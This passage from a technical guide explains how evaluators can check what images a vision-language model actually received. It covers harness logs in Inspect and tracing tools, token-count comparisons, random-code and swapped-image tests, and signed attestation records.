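Two different captures could have shrunk to the same data. To rule this out, the reader can run the same version of the harness's resizing code on the capture from step 12. The result has a third digest, d83a, and shows a ticked box. So at step 12 the harness sent the file left over from step 11.

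The model's click was a sensible response to the image it received, so the harness was at fault. A judge who saw only the recording would have called the click a perception error. Adding the captured image would have made the judge more confident in that mistake, because the tick is visible in both. The sent image without its digest would have suggested that the screenshot was taken too early. The token count wouldn't have helped, because two screenshots of the same size take the same number of tokens.

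### What Inspect keeps

Inspect's defaults suit this kind of investigation fairly well. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect keeps the bytes of inline images in its log by default. If an evaluator sets the option `--no-log-images`, Inspect still sends the images to the model but removes them from the completed log.

UK AISI's *Multimodal* explains that Inspect loads any files and web addresses named in a fixed dataset before they enter the conversation. An image that a tool adds during the run must already contain its own data. The log can therefore hold the image itself, whereas other software may record only an address whose content can change.

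A reader can still miss an image that is in the file. Inspect leaves images out of its sample summaries and stores large items once, as attachments. Its reading functions return a reference in place of each image unless the reader asks for the attachments.

The conversation in the log may also differ from the request, because an adapter converts the conversation into each provider's format. Grida's images turned into text at that step. The raw request shows the converted version, but by default Inspect saves raw requests only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that end in an error.

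UK AISI considers those first calls enough to check that the expected data is being sent. They probably aren't enough for long agent sessions, because some faults appear only later. In Anthropic's sample code, for example, pruning doesn't begin until the 29th screenshot. The option `--log-model-api` saves every call. An early version of Inspect filtered encoded images out of these raw records, so an evaluator who depends on them should open one and check that the image is there.

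A log can include every step and still misreport what the model received. Before version 0.3.284, released on 25 October 2026, the inputs in Inspect's log could change if an agent later edited a message. If an agent sent a screenshot at step 5 and replaced it with "[Image omitted]" at step 30, the log of step 5 could show the placeholder even though the model had received the screenshot. An evaluator reading a log from an earlier version might wrongly conclude that the image had never been sent.

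When an investigation changes a result, Inspect's score-editing function keeps the original score and can record who made the change and why. For example, an evaluator who removes the checkbox item from a perception score can record the reason for removing it.

### Tools that keep a reference

Companies that run AI products often use tracing tools, which record each operation in a program so that developers can find faults. OpenTelemetry, a project that sets common formats for these records, has drafted conventions for calls to AI models. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* says that programs should not record instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user asks them to, because this data is often large and sensitive. By default, a trace that follows these conventions can contain the model's name and the token count but not the image.

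Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, a user who wants to keep the model's inputs can record them in the trace, or store them elsewhere and put a reference in the trace. OpenTelemetry recommends the second method in production when the volume or sensitivity of the data is a concern. The conventions require messages to appear in the order the program sent them, and they have separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered.

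The conventions allow programs to filter or shorten the recorded messages. A developer can add a function that changes the messages before recording, and the conventions advise saving the changed version. If that function blurs a customer's name in an image, the trace will contain an image that the model never received.

OpenTelemetry's *GenAI Util*, which documents a Python library, lists three ways to represent an image in a message:

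- the image's bytes
- an identifier for a file stored elsewhere
- a web address

Only the first of the three preserves the picture. None has a field for a digest, so a reader who follows an old web address can't tell whether the file there has changed. The conventions leave the format for references to external storage still to be defined.

These rules may change. OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* is now a notice that the conventions have moved to their own repository. TrueFoundry, a company that sells AI infrastructure, reported that this repository had no official release as of 21 August 2026. Two programs that follow "the OpenTelemetry conventions" may therefore save different things, so a log should record which version it used.

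Other tools also separate the image from the record. *Multimodal Content and Attachments in Traces* describes how MLflow, a tool for tracking machine-learning work, replaces encoded image data with a reference to an attachment. Google Cloud's *Collect and view multimodal prompts and responses* gives settings that upload prompts and responses to a storage bucket and put references to them in the log.

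| Tool | What happens to the image | How a reader could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect, default | Stays in the log | Someone turns image logging off |
| OpenTelemetry conventions, default | Is not recorded | It was never there |
| MLflow, default | Moves to an attachment | Someone copies the trace without its attachments |
| Google Cloud, with uploading on | Moves to a storage bucket | Someone deletes or replaces the stored file |

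Benchmark teams publish another kind of log, the trajectory, which records an agent's run step by step. XLANG Lab publishes trajectories for agents it tests on OSWorld, along with the code that ran the agents. A trajectory with one screenshot per step has to record whether the screenshot was taken before or after the action. Otherwise, a reader may pair the agent's decision to tick a box with a screenshot in which the box is already ticked.

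### Replaying a step

With a complete log, another person can rebuild the request, see exactly what the harness sent, and send it again. Inspect's retry command instead finishes an interrupted evaluation by running the unfinished items afresh, so a retried agent task produces new screenshots. UK AISI warns against retrying logs from untrusted sources, because a retry runs code named in the log.

Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) give an example of good research practice in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, a study of when open models still need an image while writing an answer. Their records include digests of the images and outputs, and the settings, annotations and diagnostic data for each experiment.

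A program drew the study's artificial scenes using fixed random seeds, so anyone with the program and the seeds could in principle redraw a scene and use the digest to confirm that it matches. A screenshot of a live web page can't be recreated this way, so a log of an agent's work needs to include the image as well as the digest.

A replayed request may get a different answer even when the log holds an exact copy of the input, so a different answer alone doesn't show that the log is wrong. Osaka and colleagues made each comparison within a single run because the models' written reasoning could change from run to run, even with settings that always chose the most probable next token.

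Their results also suggest that the visible conversation is an incomplete record of what a model has processed. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-32B the same first 64 tokens of an answer in two conditions. The model could use the image while it processed the question in the first condition but not in the second. Cutting off its access to the image for the rest of the answer then lowered accuracy from 87 to 81 percent in the first condition and from 80 to 66 percent in the second.

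The losses differ by 8 points, with a 95 percent interval from 1 to 15, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers also blocked the image inside the model, which isn't the same as leaving it out of a request. Still, the model's later behavior depended on more than the text. A log should therefore list the images in every request, because a final transcript doesn't show which images were still present when the model answered an earlier question.

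### Storage, private data and expired links

Saving every request in full takes much more space than saving each screenshot once. If each request in a 100-step session repeats all the earlier screenshots, the requests contain 5,050 images, of which only 100 are different. At 300 kilobytes each, that is about 1.5 gigabytes instead of 30 megabytes.

A log can avoid duplicate images by storing each image once, under its digest, and listing the digests in each request. Inspect now stores repeated messages once and uses stronger compression. UK AISI reports that these two changes made logs about ten times smaller on typical agent benchmarks, with larger reductions on longer tasks. Storage cost is therefore a weak reason to omit images from evaluation logs, though it may matter for a product with millions of users.

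Logging screenshots can compromise privacy, because a screenshot of a whole desktop can include names, messages, account numbers and open tabs that have nothing to do with the task. Evaluators can avoid most of this by using test accounts with invented data. If they have to hide something, they should hide it before sending the image to the model, so that the log contains the same image the model received.

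Before version 0.3.277 of Inspect, released on 6 October 2026, turning off image logging did not remove images in tool results from the transcript. Agents usually receive screenshots as tool results, so older logs may still contain them, and anyone who shares one should check it first.

An evaluator who must delete the images can keep their digests. If another party still has a copy of an image, the digest can confirm that the copy matches what the harness sent. But a digest doesn't always protect the content. Someone who knows what a form looks like may be able to learn whether a box was ticked by recreating both versions and checking which one matches the digest. A keyed digest, which nobody can compute without a secret key, prevents this.

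References to files can stop working for ordinary reasons. When Inspect tests a Gemini model on audio or video, it uploads the file to Google's servers. UK AISI notes that Google stores such files for 48 hours and doesn't let users download them, so anyone who saved only the upload's address can't recover the recording from it. XLANG Lab kept the files that set up and score OSWorld's tasks on Google Drive, which temporarily blocked all downloads when too many people requested them. This disrupted evaluations until the team moved the files to Hugging Face.

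A digest beside each reference would show whether a replacement file is the same as the original, but it would not recover a lost file. The log should come with its own copy of the images for any result an evaluator intends to publish.

### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants, with the ability to record events automatically throughout the system's lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. Providers and the organizations that use these systems must retain the logs they control for at least six months.

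The general rule doesn't list input images among the things to record. A company whose system reads scanned job applications might need the scans to investigate a complaint, but the article leaves open whether the log must contain them. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database, the log must include the input data that led to a match, which would normally mean the face image.

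These duties don't apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An evaluator who tests a general-purpose model on a benchmark is not normally providing a high-risk system, so the article doesn't require them to save screenshots.

### Where the log ends

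The harness's log ends at the request. It can prove that the request contained a sharp, recent screenshot, but not what the provider then did with it. If the harness continued the session by passing an identifier, the request may not even contain the earlier screenshots.

Someone who runs an open model can extend the log by saving the processed image and its digest. With a commercial model, the most useful addition is the identifier that the provider assigns to each request, because it lets an evaluator ask the provider about that request instead of describing a general problem. Inspect saves these identifiers for OpenAI, Anthropic and several other providers, even when it doesn't save the raw call. The provider may not have kept the processed image, or may not be willing to share it.

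## Tests that confirm receipt

An evaluator can check what happened to an image after the harness sent it by rerunning the processing, getting a response from the provider that depends on the image's size, or asking the model a question that can be answered only from the image. The strongest of these tests requires an open model.

### Rebuilding the processed image

With an open model, the evaluator can run the image processor on the sent image and save its full output. Processors typically rescale the pixel values and may cut the image into patches, so the output usually doesn't look like a picture. The evaluator puts any patches back in order, reverses the rescaling, and checks whether the tick is still visible.

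*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), a study of whether models memorize codes from screenshots, describes a similar inspection. The researchers looked at the screenshots after Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 had processed them. They confirmed that the codes were still legible and that any replaced text was fully covered. Without the second check, a model that read the faint remains of a code might have appeared to remember it.

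The rebuilt picture shows what the software produces now. An evaluator can connect it to an earlier run only if the harness saved a digest of the processor's output during that run. If the digests match, the model received exactly this data. If they differ, the cause may be a different library version or number format, so the evaluator should compare the values directly. A match identifies the processed image but not always the original, since the two originals in a certified pair produce the same digest.

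When another company hosts the open model, the evaluator also has to check that the host uses the released processor. Vohra and Xu found that the token counts from Qwen3.8-27B's host were consistent with that processor, which shrinks an image only if it would otherwise need more than 16,384 tokens. This is good evidence about the image's size, but a host could use a different resizing filter without changing the count.

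### Making the API reject a resized image

With a closed model, the evaluator can shrink each image to the provider's documented limits before sending it. Anthropic publishes a short function that calculates the right size and returns the original dimensions if the image already fits. But the provider can start resizing images again without anyone noticing if the evaluator adds a new source of images or switches to a model with lower limits.

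Anthropic's API can return an error instead of resizing an oversized image. The developer adds `"transformations": {"oversized_image": "error"}` to an image in the request. If the API would have to shrink that image, it rejects the whole request with error 400, `invalid_request_error`, and the message gives the image's dimensions and the largest size that fits. With this setting, the API rejects a 1920 by 1080 screenshot for a standard-tier model and reports a limit of 1456 by 819, but accepts it for a high-resolution model. If a request lists several models, the image has to fit all of them.

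The setting applies to each image separately, and images without it are shrunk as usual. Several other rules stay the same:

- The API still pads the image, converts its format and corrects its orientation.
- It still rejects any image with a side over 8,000 pixels, and applies a stricter limit when a request contains more than 20 images.
- It checks images supplied by web address or file identifier after fetching them, but the error doesn't say which one was too large.
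- PDF documents don't accept the setting.

The API also rejects a marked image if it can't determine the image's dimensions. Anthropic states that the model never receives a resized version of a marked image. The token-counting service applies the same rule, so a developer can check an embedded image without running the model.

An evaluator who reaches Claude through another company's software should first send a marked image that is too large. If the request succeeds, something along the way has either removed the setting that rejects oversized images or shrunk the image. If a harness resizes the image and retries after an error, it should log the resized image as the one it sent.

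A successful request shows that the API didn't shrink what it received. The harness may still have sent a blank image, an old screenshot or a thumbnail, all of which would fit within the limits.

### Comparing token counts

A provider's reported token count gives some information about an image's size. The evaluator sends the same prompt with and without the image and compares the difference in token counts with the provider's published rule. The table applies Anthropic's rule to several things that could happen to a 4K screenshot.

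| What reaches the API | High-resolution tier | Standard tier |
|---|---|---|
| The 3840 × 2160 screenshot | 4,784 | 1,560 |
| A copy shrunk to 1920 × 1080 | 2,691 | 1,560 |
| A copy shrunk to 1280 × 720 | 1,196 | 1,196 |
| A blank 3840 × 2160 image | 4,784 | 1,560 |
| A screenshot of the wrong page, same size | 4,784 | 1,560 |
| A one-pixel placeholder | 1 | 1 |
| No image | 0 | 0 |

The count immediately exposes the placeholder and the missing image, and would usually expose an image delivered as text. But the right count doesn't prove that the model received the right picture, because the rule uses only width and height.

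The token count leaves even the image's size uncertain. On the standard tier, screenshots from a 4K display and a 1920 by 1080 display both use 1,560 tokens, although a checkbox from the 4K display arrives half as wide as one from the other. A nearly square image of 1120 by 1092 pixels also uses 1,560 tokens.

The image token count is even weaker evidence of what Gemini received. Vohra and Xu found that at the "high" setting, Gemini divided any 4:3 image into 38 by 28 tokens, regardless of its size. Gemini's reported image token count matched the prediction in all 6,447 photo requests that received an answer, but it would also have matched if Gemini had received only a thumbnail of each photo.

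Some mismatches in the token count are harmless. OpenAI warns that rounding can change the billed count by one token. Caching, which lets a provider reuse earlier parts of a conversation, can make an image seem to disappear from the count. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to monitor and control AI services, notes that Anthropic reports tokens written to and read from the cache separately. An evaluator has to add them to the ordinary input tokens to get the total.

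### Asking for a random code

An evaluator can confirm that an image's content reached the model by drawing a new random code in the image and asking the model to copy it. Six characters chosen from 32 symbols allow 32⁶ combinations, or about 1.07 billion, so a correct answer is almost certainly not a guess. This test works with any provider, whether or not its documentation is accurate.

The code must not reach the model by another route. If the evaluator types it into a web page, an agent might read it from the page source or the accessibility tree. Drawing the code in an image avoids this if the file name and description don't contain it. Each test needs a new code because the model could copy an old one from the conversation.

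A changing code can also date a screenshot. If the agent's display shows a new code every second and the harness records when each one appeared, a model that reports the code from 14:03:06 received a screenshot taken during that second. A wrong code may come from an older screenshot, so it is worth looking up in the record.

Vohra and Xu's reading test is a published version of this method, although they used it to measure legibility. Their five-character codes used 22 symbols, excluding look-alikes such as O and 0, which allows about 5.2 million combinations. They tested 20 codes at each of ten heights from 4 to 128 pixels, so the result at any one height is rough. If a model reads ten of the 20 codes at one height, its true success rate there could be anywhere from about 27 to 73 percent.

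*Hawkeye* (2026) reports a similar limit. Most of the commercial models it tested still read at least 90 percent of characters correctly in clean digital text about 5 pixels high. If errors on different characters were independent, a model with 90 percent accuracy would read a five-character code correctly 59 percent of the time, which is close to Vohra and Xu's threshold on their smallest image.

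In natural photographs, however, performance began to fall at a text height of about 20 pixels, so a model that reads a clean 6-pixel code may miss much larger lettering on a shop sign. Reading the code is also weak evidence about the rest of the image. To test the checkbox, the evaluator should print the code beside it at a similar size and treat a correct reading as encouraging evidence that the tick was legible too.

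Models seem fairly unlikely to give a confident false reading when a code is too small. Vohra and Xu examined codes less than half as tall as each model's readable size, and no model read any of them correctly. For five of the seven models, responses included a claim to have read the code or a high confidence rating in at most 14 percent of cases. The other two gave high confidence ratings in 98 percent of cases, but the ratings were for the answer that the code was unreadable.

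A code whose characters are easy to guess is a poor test of receipt. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested four chat apps on eye charts, most of them showing the letter E turned in one of four directions. Testing through the apps usefully includes any resizing they do. But on four of the seven charts, all 61 letters point the same way, so a model that guesses one direction for every letter has a one-in-four chance of getting the whole chart right.

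Outsiders can also infer some of a service's image settings by querying the model. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) suggests placing short strings near each edge of an image to find out whether the service crops it.

### Blank and swapped images

Adding codes to every item in a benchmark is inconvenient, so a more practical routine check is to rerun a sample of the questions with the images replaced or removed. *Visual Credit Audit for Multimodal Spatial Reasoning* (2026) keeps the question the same and compares four inputs: the original image, no image, a plain gray image of the same size, and another image from the same dataset.

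The evaluator should replace the image where the harness captures or loads it, because replacing it in the finished request would bypass the code most likely to lose it.

If the model scores as well with gray images as with the originals, either the originals aren't arriving or the questions don't require them. This check works best on questions that can't be answered without the image. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, gray images reduced two trained models' accuracy to zero on the study's own visual tasks. But on many established benchmarks, models keep most of their accuracy without images, so a lost image is much harder to notice.

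A randomly chosen replacement image may be too similar to the original. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) measured how strongly the text-reading features in the model PaliGemma 2 responded when the researchers replaced the image. The response fell by 36.8 percent with a blank image and 28.7 percent with random noise, but only 16.6 percent with another picture from the same set. The researchers expected this because the other picture often contains some of what the features detect.

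A better replacement changes the correct answer. For the checkbox, the evaluator can take two screenshots of the same form, one with the box ticked and one without, and ask the same question about each. A model that ignores the image and always gives the same answer gets one of the two right. A model that guesses at random gets both right a quarter of the time, so its chance of getting ten pairs right is about one in a million. If the model succeeds on all ten, the tick reached it in usable form. If it fails, the evaluator still doesn't know whether the tick was lost before it reached the model or the model ignored it.

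These checks need repeating when the model changes. In *Learning to Look*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models whether an image contained a named object, then removed all the visual content and asked again. Qwen3-VL-8B wrongly said yes in 2.5 percent of 10,752 cases, and in 31.2 percent after ordinary further training on image questions. Another open model, Gemma-4-12B, said yes in 42.9 percent.

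Replacing every visual token with the same placeholder removed the image's content but kept the input as long as it would be with a real image. If a fault inside a provider's system did the same thing, the token count would look normal.

### Asking the model what it received

Asking a model whether it can see an image gives weak evidence of what it received. Models often describe images they never received, and a model that did receive an image may be unable to identify which part of the scene it was given.

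Zhao and colleagues tested the second ability by giving Qwen3-VL-8B only a rectangular piece of a photograph and information about where the piece belonged in the full picture. They asked it to mark the visible region and scored the overlap between its answer and the true region from 0 to 1. The average score across 1,000 pieces was 0.18. The score rose when they compared each answer with the region from a different photograph, so the answers apparently didn't depend on the piece the model was shown.

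After training on this task, the model scored 0.742. The low first score therefore doesn't mean that the position information was unusable.

The model may also have misunderstood the task. In one example, it answered that the visible region was the whole picture, which makes sense if the model treats whatever it receives as complete. If the pieces' widths and heights were evenly spread over the range the researchers used, always giving that answer would have scored about 0.23. The result is a good reason not to rely on a model's account of what was cropped, though it doesn't show that a model can't notice a missing image.

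Agents often receive a screenshot and text together, so a model's report of a tick in the screenshot may be based on the accessibility tree instead. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether 11 open models could distinguish such sources. They paired each image with a caption describing a different scene, then asked what was in the image or what was in the caption.

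Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B nearly always reported the right source. Many smaller models were unreliable, and InstructBLIP-7B reported the wrong source more often than the right one. Three of the better models were then tested without the markers that showed where the image and caption were. They still reported the image well, but their accuracy on the caption fell to around chance.

These results are reassuring about large models that receive both sources with the usual markers. They don't show how a model would respond if the harness dropped the screenshot and sent only the text, because every mixed test included an image. A random code that appears only in the screenshot is a better test than asking the model where its information came from.

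### Signed records of the input

All the tests so far rely on what the provider reports or how the model behaves. In principle, the provider could issue a signed record of what the model received. Several proposals use a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer whose hardware can certify which software is running inside it. This certification is called attestation.

Ansari examined the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's Bedrock service. None of them issues a certificate that ties each output to its input, the model's weights and the protected environment in which the model ran. Anthropic and OpenAI document no way to run their models in such an environment. Google sells the underlying technology but doesn't offer it through the API for its Gemini models. Anthropic and Google sign parts of their models' reasoning, but those signatures don't certify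 the image.

Ansari expects protected inference to be feasible within two to three years, and considers product decisions the main obstacle. A certificate for each output is probably about five to ten years away. These are one researcher's ratings. A second rater checked seven of the 20 mechanisms and agreed on five.

Some smaller services already sign records. Phala, which offers AI inference in protected environments, signs a digest of the request together with a digest of the response. If the image is embedded in the request, the digest covers its bytes. If the request contains only the image's web address, the digest covers the address but not the image. The customer has to check the signature, which Phala notes ordinary web software doesn't do.

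A signed request digest doesn't show how the service resized the image. But if the service runs an open model and its attestation identifies the image-processing code, an evaluator can run the same code on the same request and reconstruct the processed image. This would be close to the test that someone running the model themselves could do.

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a similar signature for existing AI services, with an optional second digest for a request that the service has rewritten. The second digest could in principle cover a resized image, if the service treated resizing as part of the rewritten request. Guan states that the signature doesn't prove which weights the service used or rule out a hidden prompt. A dishonest provider could also sign a false record.

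IETF's *AIR v1* (2026), a draft specification, describes a receipt containing digests of the model, the input and the output. Each receipt covers one request to one model, and the draft leaves multi-step processing for later versions. If a separate service resized the image first, the receipt might not cover that step.

Two other designs come closer to certifying the model's actual input. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) records separate digests of the submitted file, its standardized version and the complete model input, and computes the last one inside the protected environment. The design is for grant applications, but for an image the three digests would cover the upload, the processed image and the full request. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the environment signs a statement that the computation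 used exactly the input each party had committed to.

*Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) describes proofs for small devices that can cover the program's reading of a sensor. If the sensor is a camera, the proof would also cover the capture of the image, which a signed API request can't do.

None of these gives a customer of the four large providers a signed digest of the processed image. For now, an evaluator has to combine the other tests, which fail in different ways.

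| Test | What a pass proves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning an open processor and matching digests | The model received exactly this processed image | Whether the model could use the detail |
| Resizing to the documented limits | The provider had no need to shrink the image under its published rules | Software that doesn't follow the rules |
| Anthropic's rejection setting | The API didn't shrink the image it received | A blank, old or already shrunken image |
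| Token count | The input used as many tokens as the expected image | The picture's content, and often its original size |
| Random code | The image arrived, and the code was legible | Other details and other requests |
| Ticked and empty versions of one form | The model received the tick and used it | The cause, if the model fails |
| Gray or missing images | The score depends on the images | The loss of individual images |
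| Asking the model what it sees | Very little | Invented descriptions and confused sources |
| Signed request digest | The signer tied this request to this response | Processing after the request, unless the evaluator can rerun it |
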